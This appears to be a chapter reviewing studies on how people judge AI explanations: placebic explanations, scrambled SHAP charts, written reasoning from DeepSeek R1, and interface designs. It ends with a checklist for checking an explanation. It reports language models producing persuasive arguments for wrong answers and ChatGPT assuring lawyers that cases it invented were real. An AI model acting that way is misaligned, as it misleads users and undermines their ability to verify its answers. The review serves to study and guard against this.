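### Training is only a partial defence

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested whether data scientists notice bad explanations, using models that predicted from census data whether a person had a high income. The participants saw charts of how much each entry, such as age or education, contributed to the prediction. Some used SHAP, and others used a type of model simple enough to chart directly.

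The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a spike at that age in the chart. They watched 11 data scientists work with the charts and asked them questions that should have led them to six such issues. On average, participants found 2.5. Only four of the 11 questioned the spike. One of the others wrote that the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

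In a survey of another 197 people with machine-learning experience, about half saw charts whose labels the researchers had rearranged so that the least important entries appeared to be the most important. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing whether people reject a false explanation. The scrambled charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but people were about as confident in the scrambled explanations as in the real ones, and just as willing to put the model into use. Few said they suspected a problem with the model or the tool. More experienced participants did somewhat better.

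Two of the reasons people gave are relevant to public tools such as Neuronpedia. Some made up a story that fitted the chart. One participant decided from a scrambled chart that a college education, a full-time job and a marriage pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense". Others trusted the tool because it was popular, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

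More detail may not help people catch a model's mistakes. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which showing people too much of a model's workings could overload them with information and lead them to follow the model when it was wrong. Displays with hundreds of cells may have the same problem, although the models in that experiment were much simpler than a transformer.

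### Explanations with nothing in them

Some explanations seem to raise trust simply by being there. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier for permission to go first. For a small job, 60 per cent agreed when the researcher gave no reason, and 94 per cent agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain the need to go first, 93 per cent agreed.

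*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as one saying the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". On all but one of the trust questions, the typical rating was higher with either kind of explanation than with none. People also found the empty explanations about as sufficient as the real ones.

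At lunch, the app recommended a salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four of the ten people given empty explanations did, as did four of the ten given real ones.

The salad result is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants given the empty explanation read that they would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. This was a promise without a reason, and the group without explanations never saw it. Some of the people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The groups were also tiny, and Eiband and colleagues report no significance tests. Their advice to compare real explanations with empty ones, as well as with none, is still sound.

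In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to decide whether a Eurovision song had been a winner or a loser, with advice from an AI. Some also saw explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI worked. These people, however, were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation. Participants tended to go with their own intuition, so people may be harder to sway on subjects where they already have opinions.

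### Good arguments for wrong answers

Language models can write persuasive explanations for wrong answers. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) describes what happens when a person gives a model a question with a wrong answer and asks it to explain the answer. On commonsense questions, people rated how convinced they were of the wrong answer before and after reading the explanation. Explanations from three commercial models made them significantly more convinced.

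Later studies report similar results for models that explain their own answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two from 2026, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found the explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that how convincing an explanation seems depends on the reader's expertise. Technical terms in a medical explanation may reassure a patient even when a doctor would notice that the reasoning is faulty.

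Palod and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, few of which the participants could solve themselves. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment. The experiment divided the 125 participants into five groups, each with a different kind of written explanation. Some read the reasoning that R1 had written before it answered, some read a summary of that reasoning, and others read arguments that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards.

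| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both sides improve people's judgement. Their figures support this only in part. People who read the full reasoning accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, and accepted right answers much more often. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as the group that read both sides. Only one-sided arguments led people to accept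 more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and the increase was just 3.8 points.

The sample is also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of roughly 7 points. The two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, which could be chance. They seem promising but unproven as an improvement over the full reasoning.

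More worryingly, participants felt they learned most about how R1 reached its answers from text written later by V3, a model that had no part in producing those answers. They said the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer for 83 per cent of V3's one-sided arguments, compared with 56.5 per cent of the written reasoning that R1 produced on its way to the answer.

Participants were also less careful when they found an explanation helpful. When they found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of its answers and judged 56 per cent of them correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. The difference may only mean that wrong answers come with reasoning that is harder to follow, in which case confusion is a useful warning sign.

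### Prompting people to think

Many of these failures involve people who accept an explanation without much thought, so one remedy is to make them think first. For example, a tool can ask for the user's answer before it shows the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such measures, called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce over-reliance on AI.

Reducing over-reliance isn't enough, because people also need to accept advice that is right. Bo and colleagues tested several ways to change how people rely on advice from language models. According to Palod and colleagues, these reduced over-reliance but did not help people rely on the advice more appropriately. The warning in the invented example had the same effect, because it made people more suspicious of everything. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's actual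 reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate, because the scores can't separate right from wrong answers that have the same confidence.

### Something to check against

People seem to judge explanations better when they have something to compare them with. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues summarise, explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given links to sources or when the explanation was inconsistent. Readers can look up facts in a source, and they can notice a contradiction without outside knowledge.

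People can also check an explanation against an image. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020), participants predicted whether a system would correctly answer a question about a picture. When the system was wrong, people who relied more on its explanations tended to predict its performance better. This doesn't prove that the explanations helped, because careful people may both read explanations and predict well. But the participants could see the picture, and an explanation that mentioned a dog where there was only a cat would have revealed the system's mistake.

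Users of activation displays rarely have anything similar, because their only view of the computation is the one the tool provides.

### Follow-up questions

A chat window lets users question an explanation. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found in a game-like experiment that interactive explanations had a strong influence on how much people said they trusted an AI. Participants wanted short explanations of why something had happened and what could change it. They were also more willing to tolerate errors when the process seemed transparent and open to their participation. The risk is that a user who enjoys asking questions may become more forgiving of wrong answers. The sample was moderate and the study relied on self-reported trust, so it doesn't show whether interaction helped anyone catch an error.

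A follow-up answer also comes from the same source as the explanation, so it can repeat the same error, as when ChatGPT assured the New York lawyers that the cases it had invented were real. Asking "Are you sure?" produces more text, while asking "What would the result have been with a higher income?" can make the software run the subject model again and report the new result. Designers could have the chat answer questions of the second kind with a new run and mark every other reply as unverified. To evaluate the chat, they would need to count how many false explanations people reject with and without it.

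### Easier layouts

Long explanations are tiring to read, and a better layout might leave people more energy to judge them. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive display of the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 writes before it answers. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides the text into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the first solution, and summarizes each one. One layout shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other as a timeline. In both, readers can click on a phase and go step by step to R1's original words.

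Eighteen people from various fields each studied three pieces of reasoning, one as plain text and one in each layout.

| | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of their summary of R1's strategy, 0 to 2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share spent on checking (median) | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Ease of the task out of 7 (median) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
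| People who found the step where R1 became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| People who judged R1's answer correctly | 17 | 17 | 16 |

People wrote better summaries with ReTrace and found the work easier. Of the 18 participants, 17 preferred it to plain text, and one compared the plain version to "a book without chapters". The very small errors in the second row mean little because the display states how much of the reasoning went into checking.

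ReTrace did not help people judge whether an answer was correct, but it had little room to, because the problems were easy and 17 of 18 people were already right with plain text. A fair test would need harder problems and more wrong answers. It would also need some wrong summaries from Gemini, to see whether people click through to the original text and notice the errors. Like Palod and colleagues' experiment, this one concerns written reasoning, and Felder and colleagues do not claim that the reasoning reflects the computation inside R1.

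Zhang and colleagues designed SketchXplain to explain image classifications with simple line drawings instead of heatmaps. People interpreted the drawings of facial expressions faster than heatmaps, and drawings of skin lesions helped lay people diagnose them. But the software adjusts each drawing to resemble both the photograph and the classifier's predicted label, so if the classifier mistakes fear for surprise, the drawing may well look surprised.

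### Checking one explanation

A user with one explanation and a few minutes can take the following steps. They come from separate studies, and nobody has tested the list as a whole.

1. *Answer the question first.* Write down an answer, or at least the facts that ought to matter, before reading the explanation. Kaur and colleagues' participants made up stories to fit scrambled charts, which is harder to do with a written expectation on the table. If it is possible to check the answer directly, do that instead. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew a problem judged 80 per cent of the answers correctly with no explanation at all.

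2. *Cross out whatever would fit any answer.* "The algorithm calculated this from your details" would be equally true of a different recommendation. People trusted Eiband and colleagues' app about as much with sentences like this as with real explanations. If nothing remains, treat the answer as unexplained.

3. *Compare the text with the display.* Find each word or feature that the text names, and check its score and its sign. Read the numbers if the tool provides them, because length and neighbouring words distort how dark a word seems. If the display marks something odd, such as a full stop, take it seriously. Kayser and colleagues' clinicians caught more of the AI's mistakes with text and a heatmap together than with text alone.

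4. *Ask for the case against the answer.* Put this as a request for the best reasons the answer might be wrong, since "Are you sure?" invites reassurance. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted the fewest wrong answers when they read both sides, though the advantage was small enough to be chance.

5. *Change what the explanation names and run the model again.* Keep everything else the same, as in the repair-request example. Then change something that the text doesn't mention, and run the original twice to see how much the answer varies anyway. This is the only step that tests the explanation against the model's behaviour, and it would probably have exposed Kaur and colleagues' scrambled charts, since changing an entry that the model barely used would barely have moved the prediction.

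6. *Judge the answer separately.* A true statement about an X-ray made clinicians more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. An explanation that passes the first five steps may describe the model's reasons correctly, and the reasons may still be bad ones. For a decision about health, money or law, look for evidence that didn't come from the model.
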